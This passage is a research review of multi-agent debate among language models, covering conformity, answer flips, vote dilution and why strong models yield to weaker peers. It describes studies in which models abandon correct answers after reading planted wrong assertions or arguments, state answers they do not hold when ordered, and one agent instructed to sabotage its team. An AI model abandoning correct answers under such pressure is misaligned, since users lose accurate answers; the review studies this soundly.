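When agents reconsidered alone, they made 727 corrections and 452 new errors. Agents that changed their answers only after reading reasoning got worse slightly more often than they got better, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

On the disputed questions, the agents' individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read each other's reasoning. The exchange did not make the majority vote more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after the second round, whether or not the agents read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 wrong majority answers but made 107 correct ones wrong. It also used 57% more tokens (word fragments).

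Individual gains can be lost like this because an agent's change of answer affects the vote only if it changes the majority. If three of five agents are already right, the other two can correct themselves without affecting the result, while on another question, one agent switching from right to wrong can overturn a correct 3–2 majority.

Other models differ greatly from GPT-4o in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers'. In the no-peer control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers to disputed questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. Subtracting the control rate from the debate rate would therefore give a negative estimate of peer influence for this model. Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring conformity only among agents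 that kept their answer in the control.

### Bare answers without a speaker

An agent that switches after reading "Agent 2's answer: C" may be reacting only to the answer, not deferring to Agent 2. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by showing models an answer without any peers. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six unattributed lines that each stated "The answer is X", and answered again. X was whichever wrong option the model rated most likely.

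The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the prompt included the assertions. They abandoned 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check, 19.7% when six neutral reminders replaced the assertions, and 15.2% when the six lines named an option that did not exist.

Attributing the lines to speakers changed the figure much less than adding the answer had. The figure fell to 57.4% when each line began with a label such as "Person 1", and rose to 79.4% when a panel of expert professors gave the answer. Unattributed lines could also help, as six lines with the right answer corrected 63.1% of the models' errors.

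Much of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt asserts. However, a model may treat an unattributed line as information from whoever wrote the prompt, which could carry more weight than a remark by "Person 1". The models were also small and had to answer immediately.

### Arguments for wrong answers

Hao and colleagues tested the pull of argument more directly. They took 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had given up correct answers after reading its peers' reasoning. In each case they presented the correct option to the model as its own previous answer and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The peer's message took four forms:

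- the bare answer
- the answer with a claim that it was correct
- generic text that called the answer "reasonable and appropriate" without touching the question
- a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself, written by GPT-5.4

The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in per cent.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
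| Claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted an answer more often when it came with a specific argument than with generic text, by 9, 25 and 18 points. This suggests that arguments influence models even when the arguments are wrong, although the specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, which may explain part of the difference. Generic text had no consistent effect. Compared with the plain claim, it raised adoption by 13 points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12 in DeepSeek and hardly changed it in Qwen. In a second run with different materials, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by only 2 points over the bare answer, and the specific argument raised it by another 12.

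These rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the cases came from questions on which GPT-4o was easy to mislead. In GPT-4o's column, the "previous answer" shown to the model also matched its real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, its real first answer was the one the peer was now proposing, so some of its apparent adoptions were returns to an answer it had given before.

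### Ten copies and three ways to fail

A peer's reasoning also makes the prompt longer, and a long prompt can confuse a small model regardless of its content. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, includes a control for this. Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the reasoning of its nine peers. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

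They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and on five difficult subjects from MMLU. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Every column of figures except the first gives the accuracy of the group's vote.

| Model and questions | One agent, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
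| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU subjects | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU subjects | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU subjects | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

On arithmetic, ten copies of Qwen did much better in debate than a single agent, but they did slightly better still without reading one another's responses. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although chance could explain the margins for Llama. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

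Bertalanič and Fortuna describe conformity as one of three ways in which debate failed. On the MMLU subjects, 90.1% of Qwen's agents gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the group was right less often after debate. They measure conformity as the share of agents whose answer matched the most common peer answer from the previous round, which was 85.5% for these agents. That figure includes agents that already held the answer, so it overstates how many switched to it.

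Extra text can also disrupt an agent's reasoning, an effect called contextual fragility. After reading their peers' responses, Ministral's agents abandoned correct arithmetic answers 70.0% of the time. They agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%), so they were not converging on a shared mistake. Compared with self-correction, debate lowered the vote's accuracy by 28 points, and unrelated text alone lowered it by 17.

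A limit on response length may have contributed. On the arithmetic problems, agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn. When the same limit applied to the MMLU subjects, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate responses ended without a readable answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit on those subjects from 26.3 points to 3.3. Nearly all the arithmetic responses contained an answer, but the limit may still have shortened the working.

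The remaining failure is consensus collapse, in which some agents have the right answer but lose the vote. At the end of Ministral's arithmetic debates, at least one of the ten agents was right on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Such a gap does not prove that debate caused the failure, because ten agents that disagree about a four-option question will often include one that is right by luck. Llama's gap on the MMLU subjects was also wider after self-correction (41.7 points) than after debate (24.3).

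Tracking individual problems gives better evidence. In 100 cases, Ministral's group solved an arithmetic problem through self-correction but failed it in debate. At least one agent had the right answer before the debate began in 96 of those cases, and a majority did in 56.

Debate did beat self-correction in two small trials of 100 questions each. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, running in its reasoning mode, scored 90.0% on the MMLU subjects with debate and 87.0% with self-correction. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on arithmetic with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. But debate did not help the Qwen3-8B team on arithmetic or the mixed team on MMLU. Like the small models, the larger Qwen2.5-32B did worse with debate, scoring 58.6% on arithmetic compared with 63.0% with self-correction.

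### Answers that come before the reasons

Batra and colleagues looked for the moment an agent's answer changes. They ran three-agent debates with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, then replayed each response in which an agent had changed its answer. In the replay, they made the agent answer immediately after reading its peers' messages, before it could write any reasoning. For comparison, they did the same with changes agents had made while reconsidering alone.

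Qwen's forced answer already matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes it made in debate, but in only 22.3% of those it made alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In roughly half to two thirds of the changes made in debate, then, reading the peers' responses was enough to produce the new answer, without the argument the agent wrote afterwards.

An agent that switches this quickly may still be responding to argument, since it has just read its peers' reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the peers' messages and measuring the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. In Qwen, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, while the reasoning without its final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On the paper's logarithmic scale, these are shifts of 0.59 and 1.31, so reasoning accounts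 for 69% of the total in Qwen, compared with 60% in Gemma. Some of the reasoning's influence may still come from the answer, which can usually be inferred from the argument without its last line.

The label on a text also changed its influence on the agent. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on a peer's message and the agent's own earlier response without changing either text. The odds shifted towards the text labelled as the agent's own by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model.

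All three models gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to whether it was described as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description.

Most groups settled on the answer they had favoured from the start. When three agents began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone.

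### What a model still represents when it gives in

Psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which a person goes along with a group, from private acceptance, in which the person comes to agree with it. *Silent Dissent*, by Ziang Ni and Peng Zou, looks for a similar difference inside language models.

The experiments use two-hop questions, which depend on an intermediate fact that never appears in the conversation. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to recall that the church is in Spain and that Spain's capital is Madrid. After the model answers Madrid, three scripted peers all say Rome, which would be correct if the church were in Italy.

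Just before the agent gives its second answer, Ni and Zou read its internal state with the Jacobian lens, which translates the numbers in one of the model's layers into a ranking of the words the model is poised to produce. They measure how often "Spain" is among the top 100 of more than 128,000 entries, then subtract the same figure for an unrelated country to get a score. A score of 0 means "Spain" appears in the top 100 as often as the unrelated country, and the highest score is 1.

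A second version replaced the agent's first answer in the transcript with the words "(answer submitted)". The scores below are for the agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

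Agents of the first three models still represented the premise of their first answer while they stated their peers' answer. Llama showed almost no trace of it until Ni and Zou hid the first answer. An agent does not need to see its first answer to represent the premise, because with "Madrid" gone from the transcript, the model must have worked out "Spain" from the question again. With its first answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B also adopted its peers' answer on 89% of the questions instead of 8%, so seeing its own answer had apparently kept it from switching.

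Ni and Zou do not conclude that these agents privately believe their first answer. A model may work out "Spain" from the question's mention of the Sagrada Familia, whatever answer it then gives. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models.

A low score also doesn't show that an agent has come to accept the peers' answer. In one check, a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed, and nearly all complied. Their scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to almost zero for the other models, although nobody had tried to convince them.

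The evidence is stronger if the premise can still influence the answer. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards the original premise. At the push strength that worked best, which they chose after seeing the results, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing towards an unrelated premise had that effect in 8% and 9% of trials, respectively. Pushing Gemma or Llama towards the original premise did not bring the original answer back.

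In the first round of unscripted debates, a vote based on readings of the models' internal states was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the vote based on internal states was 71% accurate, compared with 76% for the vote on stated answers.

### Why studies disagree about the direction of change

Some studies find that most answer changes during debate are from wrong to correct, and others find that most are from correct to wrong. The results differ partly because a group that starts with more correct answers has more that can become wrong. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a new debate method, 14.85% of answers in a standard debate on MMLU went from correct to wrong and only 6.11% from wrong to correct. But about 82% of the answers were correct to begin with, so 18% of the initially correct answers became wrong and 33% of the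 initially wrong ones became correct.

In Hao and colleagues' disputed questions, by contrast, only 37% of first answers were correct. Among the agents that had kept their answer in the control, there were 349 flips from wrong to correct and 295 from correct to wrong. The two kinds of flip occurred at similar rates, in 19% of the wrong answers that could have flipped and 20% of the correct ones.

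An agent with a wrong answer can also only copy the right one from a peer if some peer has it. In 1,811 cases, an agent started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control. No peer was correct in 49% of these cases, and the majority was correct in 11%. When at least one peer was correct, 38% of the agents switched to the right answer after seeing only the peers' answers.

Agents that started with a wrong answer were far more likely to correct it when more of their peers were right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed the answers of four scripted peers to 250 agents that had first answered wrongly. The agents then chose the right answer in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

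Correct agents depend on support in the same way. In the five-agent experiment, correct agents that three of their four peers agreed with switched to a wrong answer in 6% of cases after seeing only their peers' answers. Those that no peer agreed with switched in 68% of cases, and in 96% when they also read their peers' reasoning.

Models differ most when the majority is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which tests logical reasoning, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. When the majority was wrong, some models reached the right answer clearly more often than others.

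The results also depend on the choice of questions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares how well a debating panel and a single model judge whether a source text supports a statement. When the two disagreed, the panel was correct in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

Replacing the single model reversed several of that paper's comparisons, though the questions and prompt format stayed the same. On one dataset, a large positive difference became a small negative one when a reasoning model replaced a smaller model. Unless the panel and the single agent run on the same model, the comparison mixes the effect of debate with the difference between models.

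## Why do stronger models sometimes give in to weaker ones?

Copies of one model don't differ much in what they know, but in a mixed group one agent often knows much more than the others, and the hope is that its better answers will spread. Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They ran two rounds of debate in groups of three on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Each result averages five runs of 100 questions.

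The table gives the mixed groups' accuracy on MMLU, in per cent.

| Group | Strongest member alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 82.6 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 82.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 82.6 | 65.8 | 58.8 |
| One of each | 82.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.6 |
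| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 55.6 | 40.0 | 28.0 |

### Vote dilution and debate loss

GPT-4o-mini scores 82.6% alone, but a group of GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents scores 58.8% after debate. Most of this 23.8-point drop comes from vote dilution, because two Mistral agents that pick the same wrong option outvote GPT-4o-mini. Vote dilution had lowered the score by 16.8 points, to 65.8%, before any agent read another's answer. The debate itself lowered it by the remaining 7.0 points, so comparing the final score with GPT-4o-mini's alone would make the debate look more than three times as harmful as it was.

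Dilution depends on the type of question. On GSM8K, the same group's vote scored 90.2%, only 3.0 points below GPT-4o-mini alone, although a single Mistral agent solves just 34.2% of the problems. Two agents that both get a math problem wrong rarely give the same wrong number, but on a four-option question they often choose the same wrong letter.

The group's 90.2% accuracy also implies that it mostly chose GPT-4o-mini's answer when all three agents disagreed. The two Mistral agents were each right on 34.2% of the problems, so one or both can have been right on at most 68.4%. On roughly a fifth of the problems, then, GPT-4o-mini must have been the only agent with the right answer, and the group still answered correctly.

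Debate can lower the group's score even when the stronger agent keeps its answer. Suppose GPT-4o-mini correctly answers B, one Mistral agent answers A and the other answers C, and the three-way split is resolved in favor of B. If the second Mistral agent reads the first one's reasoning and switches to A, the group answers A by two votes to one. A fall in group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the stronger model gave in.

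### How firm the losses are

Ten groups, including those made up of a single model, debated three question sets, giving 30 comparisons between the vote before debate and the vote after it. Accuracy fell in 21 and rose in nine, but the error bars (one standard error either side) overlap or touch in 20 of the 30. In the ten clearer cases, accuracy fell in seven and rose in three. Because each group answered the same questions before and after debate, a paired test might detect more clear changes.

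All seven clear losses occurred in groups with at least one Mistral agent. The three clear gains occurred in groups with a single GPT-4o-mini agent. The group that paired it with two Llama agents rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, and the group with one of each model rose from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. Debate can evidently undo some of the dilution from weaker agents when those agents recognize a better answer. CommonsenseQA was the only dataset where every group lost accuracy, though only two of those ten losses are clear.

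Wynn and colleagues emphasize that debate can hurt performance even when the stronger models are in the majority. The evidence from groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents is weak, since no loss exceeded 2.2 points and all were within the error bars. The claim rests on the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. But three Llama agents debating one another also lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4 points on these benchmarks, so about half of the mixed group's loss did not require a weaker agent.

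Even so, there is little practical reason to add weaker agents. Across the seven mixed groups and three question sets, debate beat the strongest member working alone only once, by 1.4 points. One Llama agent debating two Mistral agents finished at 28.0% on MMLU, worse than a single Mistral agent (34.0%). *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that debate also lowered accuracy when models graded answers, in every configuration tested.

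### Who changes their answer

Wynn and colleagues checked whether individual agents gave in by counting switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, grouped by how many other agents shared the correct answer. These switches were most common when no other agent agreed and became rarer as more did. Some agents that kept a correct answer in the first round gave it up in the second.

Strength did not predict which models gave in. On GSM8K, the strongest and weakest models both made far fewer harmful flips than Llama, which falls between them in strength.

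Peer pressure may explain the link between peer agreement and these flips, but question difficulty would produce a similar pattern. An agent is more likely to be alone with a right answer on a hard or misleading question, where its own answer is probably unstable. The experiment has no control condition without peers, so some of these flips might have happened anyway.

If agents give up answers they know are right to reach agreement, rewarding correct answers should make them do so less often. Political scientists have found that survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct ones. Wynn and colleagues borrowed this idea, telling the agents that each correct answer earned a payoff of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and that their goal was to maximize the total. Harmful flips did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more frequent.

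This counts against a simple preference for agreement, though not decisively. Payment can get a person to give the right answer when they know it but would rather give another, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot tell which answer is right. The new prompt also still asked for "an updated answer", which may itself encourage change.

### Puzzles with a provable answer

A stronger agent should find it easier to persuade its peers when it can prove its answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* uses logic puzzles, where such proof is possible. The agents have to work out whether each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either.

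In one short example, exactly one of three characters is a spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet's statement is true, so she is not a knave, and Uma's is false. Xavier can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true, and knaves always lie. He can't be a knight either, because then neither he nor Violet would be a knave, and his statement would be false. So Xavier is the spy, which makes Uma the knave and Violet the knight. Any agent that follows this reasoning can check each step.

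The agents worked mostly in teams of three. Each agent first solved the puzzle alone. The team then debated one character at a time, with agents revising their full solutions after each debate, and voted on every character's role at the end. A supervising model broke ties. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved completely.

| Characters in the puzzle | Average agent, before | Vote, before | Average agent, after | Vote, after |
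|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 |
| 6 | 27.1 | 6.0 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

The first vote was less accurate than the average agent, as would be expected if two mistaken agents often outvoted a lone correct one or the votes split three ways. Debate then raised accuracy by 33 to 52 points, a far larger change than any in Wynn and colleagues' experiment. Persuasion may not explain the whole gain, because the agents also got many more attempts at each puzzle, and no control group got those extra attempts without debate.

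The study's best-known figures concern agents that began a round sharing a wrong answer with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended that round with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These figures measure how often a model corrects an error it shares with the majority. They are weak evidence of whether a strong model that is already right will hold out against weaker ones.

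Other results in the study are more direct evidence about whether strong agents give in to weaker ones, and they are fairly reassuring. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. In a regression over 745 debates, teams whose strong agent started in the minority reached less agreement than other teams, but their final accuracy was no lower after controlling for initial accuracy. If strong agents had been giving in, we would expect more agreement and worse answers.

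Team composition mattered more than the format of the debate. Teams of strong models beat teams of weak ones at every level of difficulty, and changes to the order or length of the debate made little difference. The best mixed team slightly outperformed three copies of GPT-5 nano, which the paper attributes to diversity. But the mixed team also contained two other strong models, which may explain some or all of the gain. Similarly, teams of four did better than teams of three, but the added agent was always the strongest one.

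Showing agents one another's confidence scores had little effect. It raised the share of correctly identified roles by an estimated 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. This may be partly because the scores are a poor guide to ability. In one team, the most accurate model reported low confidence and the least accurate reported medium confidence, so an agent that trusted the scores would have followed the wrong peer.

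The paper also describes a "strong model paradox". On eight-character puzzles, agents that received sound reasoning from GPT-5 mini ended up correct 80% of the time, compared with 93% for agents that received it from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The paper attributes this to weak models being unable to judge the quality of an argument. But GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, while GPT-5 mini's teammates were both weaker than it was. The gap could therefore also arise because the agents receiving GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning were more capable.

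### When giving in would be reasonable

Whether a stronger agent should yield depends on what it believes about its peers. Suppose GPT-4o-mini, with a solo accuracy of 82.6%, answers B to a four-option MMLU question, while two Mistral agents, each with a solo accuracy of 34.0%, answer A. Suppose also that the agents' errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options.

If B is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.826 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.040. If A is right, it is 0.058 × 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.0067. B is about six times as likely as A, so GPT-4o-mini should keep its answer.

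If the agent instead assumes that the other two are as accurate as itself, the chances become 0.826 × 0.058 × 0.058 for B and 0.058 × 0.826 × 0.826 for A, which makes A about 14 times as likely. The agent should now switch to A, even though the two messages are the same.

Doubt about the particular question can also lead an agent to give in. Even an agent that judges its Mistral peers accurately should prefer A if it initially gave B less than about a 44% chance. It could be this unsure on many questions and still average 82.6%. Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models gave in more often in subjects where they knew less.

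On this account, a strong model may give in because it cannot identify itself as the stronger one. Researchers could test this by telling the agents which of them is strongest.

### Telling the team who the expert is

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, borrowed from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to people stranded at sea. One agent had the reasoning behind an expert ranking by the US Coast Guard. The score was the total distance between the team's ranking and the Coast Guard's.

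The experimenters named the expert in prompts designed to make the others defer. This improved the team's result only modestly, and the team still did substantially worse than the expert did alone. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams do match their expert once they know who it is.

They found the same weakness on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and three other question sets, using 100 problems from each. The teams combined models of different strength, and the full pool ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even when the prompt named the agent with the most expertise on the problem, teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. (A team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% is 25% lower.) An automatic search had tuned the prompt's wording for each question set, so clumsy phrasing is an unlikely cause.

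Not knowing which model is stronger can therefore be only part of the explanation. It probably does play a part, since Batra and colleagues found that agents give weight to a peer's stated track record. But these teams' larger failure was that they didn't make good use of the expert's knowledge even after learning who had it.

Pappu and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the agents tended to compromise. If the expert ranks an item first and the others rank it ninth, the team may settle on fifth. Teams that compromised more did worse, and the tendency grew with team size. This explains the results on ranking tasks well, but it is less convincing for multiple-choice questions, where no answer lies halfway between A and C and the non-experts can outvote the expert. The shortfall on those questions, like the 23.8 points in the first example, combines dilution with any effect of the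 discussion itself.

A team that gives every member a similar say loses much of what its expert knows, but it also limits the harm from a single bad member. When one agent had instructions to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell.

### Two copies of the same mistake

The most general explanation is that agents treat each message as evidence, whoever wrote it and however it relates to the others. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, put this into a mathematical model. They suppose that an agent answers by inferring a "concept", an underlying idea of what the question is about and how to solve it. Write *θ* for a concept, *x* for the question, *z*ⱼ for agent *j*'s last response and *φ* for the agent's own training and settings. The weight the agent gives to a concept is then proportional to

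P(*θ* | *φ*) × P(*x* | *θ*, *φ*) × P(*z*₁ | *θ*, *φ*) × … × P(*z*ₙ | *θ*, *φ*).

The first two terms represent the agent's own view of the question. Each of the other terms represents a response from the last round and raises the weight of any concept that would make that response likely.

Suppose an agent's own view, including its earlier response, favours the right concept by 5 to 1, and that a wrong message is three times as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. After one such message, the agent still favours the right concept by 5 to 3, but after two, it favours the wrong one by 9 to 5.

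The multiplication also treats the messages as independent evidence. Two copies of Mistral that share a misconception are closer to one source than two, but the formula counts both in full. A stronger agent could discount them only if it had information that they were copies or unreliable.

Estornell and Liu derive three results from this model about how similarity affects debate. In a debate among identical agents, the chance that a round changes the leading concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. If enough responses share one concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next response, regardless of the question. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception.

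Wynn and colleagues take this theory to imply that mixing abilities should improve debate, and present their own results as evidence against it. Their results conflict with the theory less than this suggests, because the theorems show that similarity among agents can trap a group, not that a weaker agent will help a stronger one. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents is mixed, but two identical models form its majority, so the formula would predict trouble. The group with one of each model has no such pair, and it made clear gains on two of the three question sets. This evidence is only suggestive, because on both sets that group's vote before debate was also the least accurate of any group containing GPT-4o-mini, which left more room to improve.

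Estornell and Liu's own experiments give little support for mixing models of different ability. They ran ten rounds of debate with six agents, either six copies of one model or three copies each of two. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88%, six copies of Mistral 19%, and the mixed team 56%. On high-school questions from MMLU, the same teams scored 74%, 65% and 69%. In all 12 comparisons (three pairs of models on four question sets), the mixed team scored lower than six copies of whichever model did better in debate, sometimes by only a point.

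To reduce the echo, they also removed near-duplicate responses between rounds, kept the most relevant ones, and had a model correct errors in them. With all three changes, the arithmetic score of the GPT-3.5 and Mistral team rose from 56% to 68%, still 20 points below the score of six copies of GPT-3.5 in an ordinary debate.

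## When does a model hold on to its own answer?

Estornell and Liu's formula gives a response the same weight whoever wrote it, but in an ordinary debate, each agent's prompt identifies which response is the agent's own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues added this information to a mathematical model of debate, then ran debates with and without it to measure how much it affects whether agents keep their answers.

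### Beliefs as counts

The model represents an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total count, so with counts of 3 and 1 it gives the first answer 75% of the time. After every round, the agent reads its own previous answer and its peer's, then adds *w*ₒ to the count for its own and *w*ₚ to the count for its peer's. The two weights are equal if the agent ignores who wrote each answer.

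Suppose the agent and its peer disagreed in the last round. Before the update, the agent has a count of *b*ₒ for its own answer and *b*ₚ for its peer's. *N* is the total of all its counts after the update. Then

conformity = (*b*ₚ + *w*ₚ) / *N*

obstinacy = (*b*ₒ + *w*ₒ) / *N*

conformity − obstinacy = (*b*ₚ − *b*ₒ) / *N* + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ) / *N*

The first fraction in the last line reflects what the agent believed before the update. The second is identity bias, which comes only from the labels.

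Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for its own answer and 1 for its peer's. If both answers have a weight of 1, the counts become 4 and 2, and the agent keeps its answer with probability 4/6. If the word "peer" raises the weight of the other answer to 4, the counts become 4 and 5. The agent then follows its peer with probability 5/9, even though the initial count for its own answer was three times as high. The belief term is −2/9 and the identity term is +3/9.

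Labels can also make an agent stubborn. If the same agent gives its own answer a weight of 4 and its peer's a weight of 1, it keeps its answer with probability 7/9. An unbiased agent with counts of 6 and 1 that gives both answers a weight of 1 would keep its answer just as often, so an observer can't tell from a kept answer whether the agent had a strong belief or a bias towards itself.

Choi and colleagues fitted this model to their debates and compared the fitted values with the measured ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions from MMLU, the fitted gap between conformity and obstinacy was 0.452 and the measured gap was 0.435. The fit was looser on GPQA, where the fitted gap was 0.483 and the measured gap was 0.392.

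### What happens without the labels

The standard prompt introduces the agent's previous response with "This was your most recent opinion" and then lists other agents' opinions. The anonymised version lists all the responses, including the agent's own, as agents' opinions in random order. The main experiments used five copies of one model, and each copy read one other copy's response.

Identical agents make the test cleaner. Their first answers come from the same beliefs, so when one agent answers A and the other answers B, either agent is equally likely to be the one that answered A. Differences in belief therefore cancel out on average, and the gap between conformity and obstinacy should be zero without labels. The table shows the gap after the first round of debate, with labels and then without. A positive number means that agents adopted their peer's answer more often than they kept their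 own.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU (medicine) | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
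| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

With labels, conformity exceeded obstinacy in 18 of the 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which was clearly stubborn on GSM8K and slightly so on the medical questions. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, where agents adopted their peer's answer after 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own after 19.2%. Without labels, those figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

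Some gaps remained. Llama's gap on the medical questions went from 0.151 to −0.157, and Mistral kept about half of its stubbornness on GSM8K. Identical agents have no obvious way to tell which of two unlabelled responses is theirs, so these gaps may be due to chance or to some detail of the set-up.

In one published transcript, labels led a Llama agent to abandon a correct answer. Asked about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection, the agent correctly chose a temporary deficiency of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued for trouble with milk sugar but chose fructose intolerance. With labels, the agent worked through the options again and reached the right answer again, but then switched to its peer's answer "considering the agents' opinions". Without labels, it kept the right answer.

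In the second round, the labels had a larger effect than in the first. They had a smaller effect when agents read four peers instead of one, and when the agents had different personas, such as doctor or programmer. Agents did not defer to the doctor on the medical questions. They followed it after 52% of disagreements, compared with 64% for a generic assistant, and anonymity cut both rates by a third. (The rates match 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14, so the samples may be very small.)

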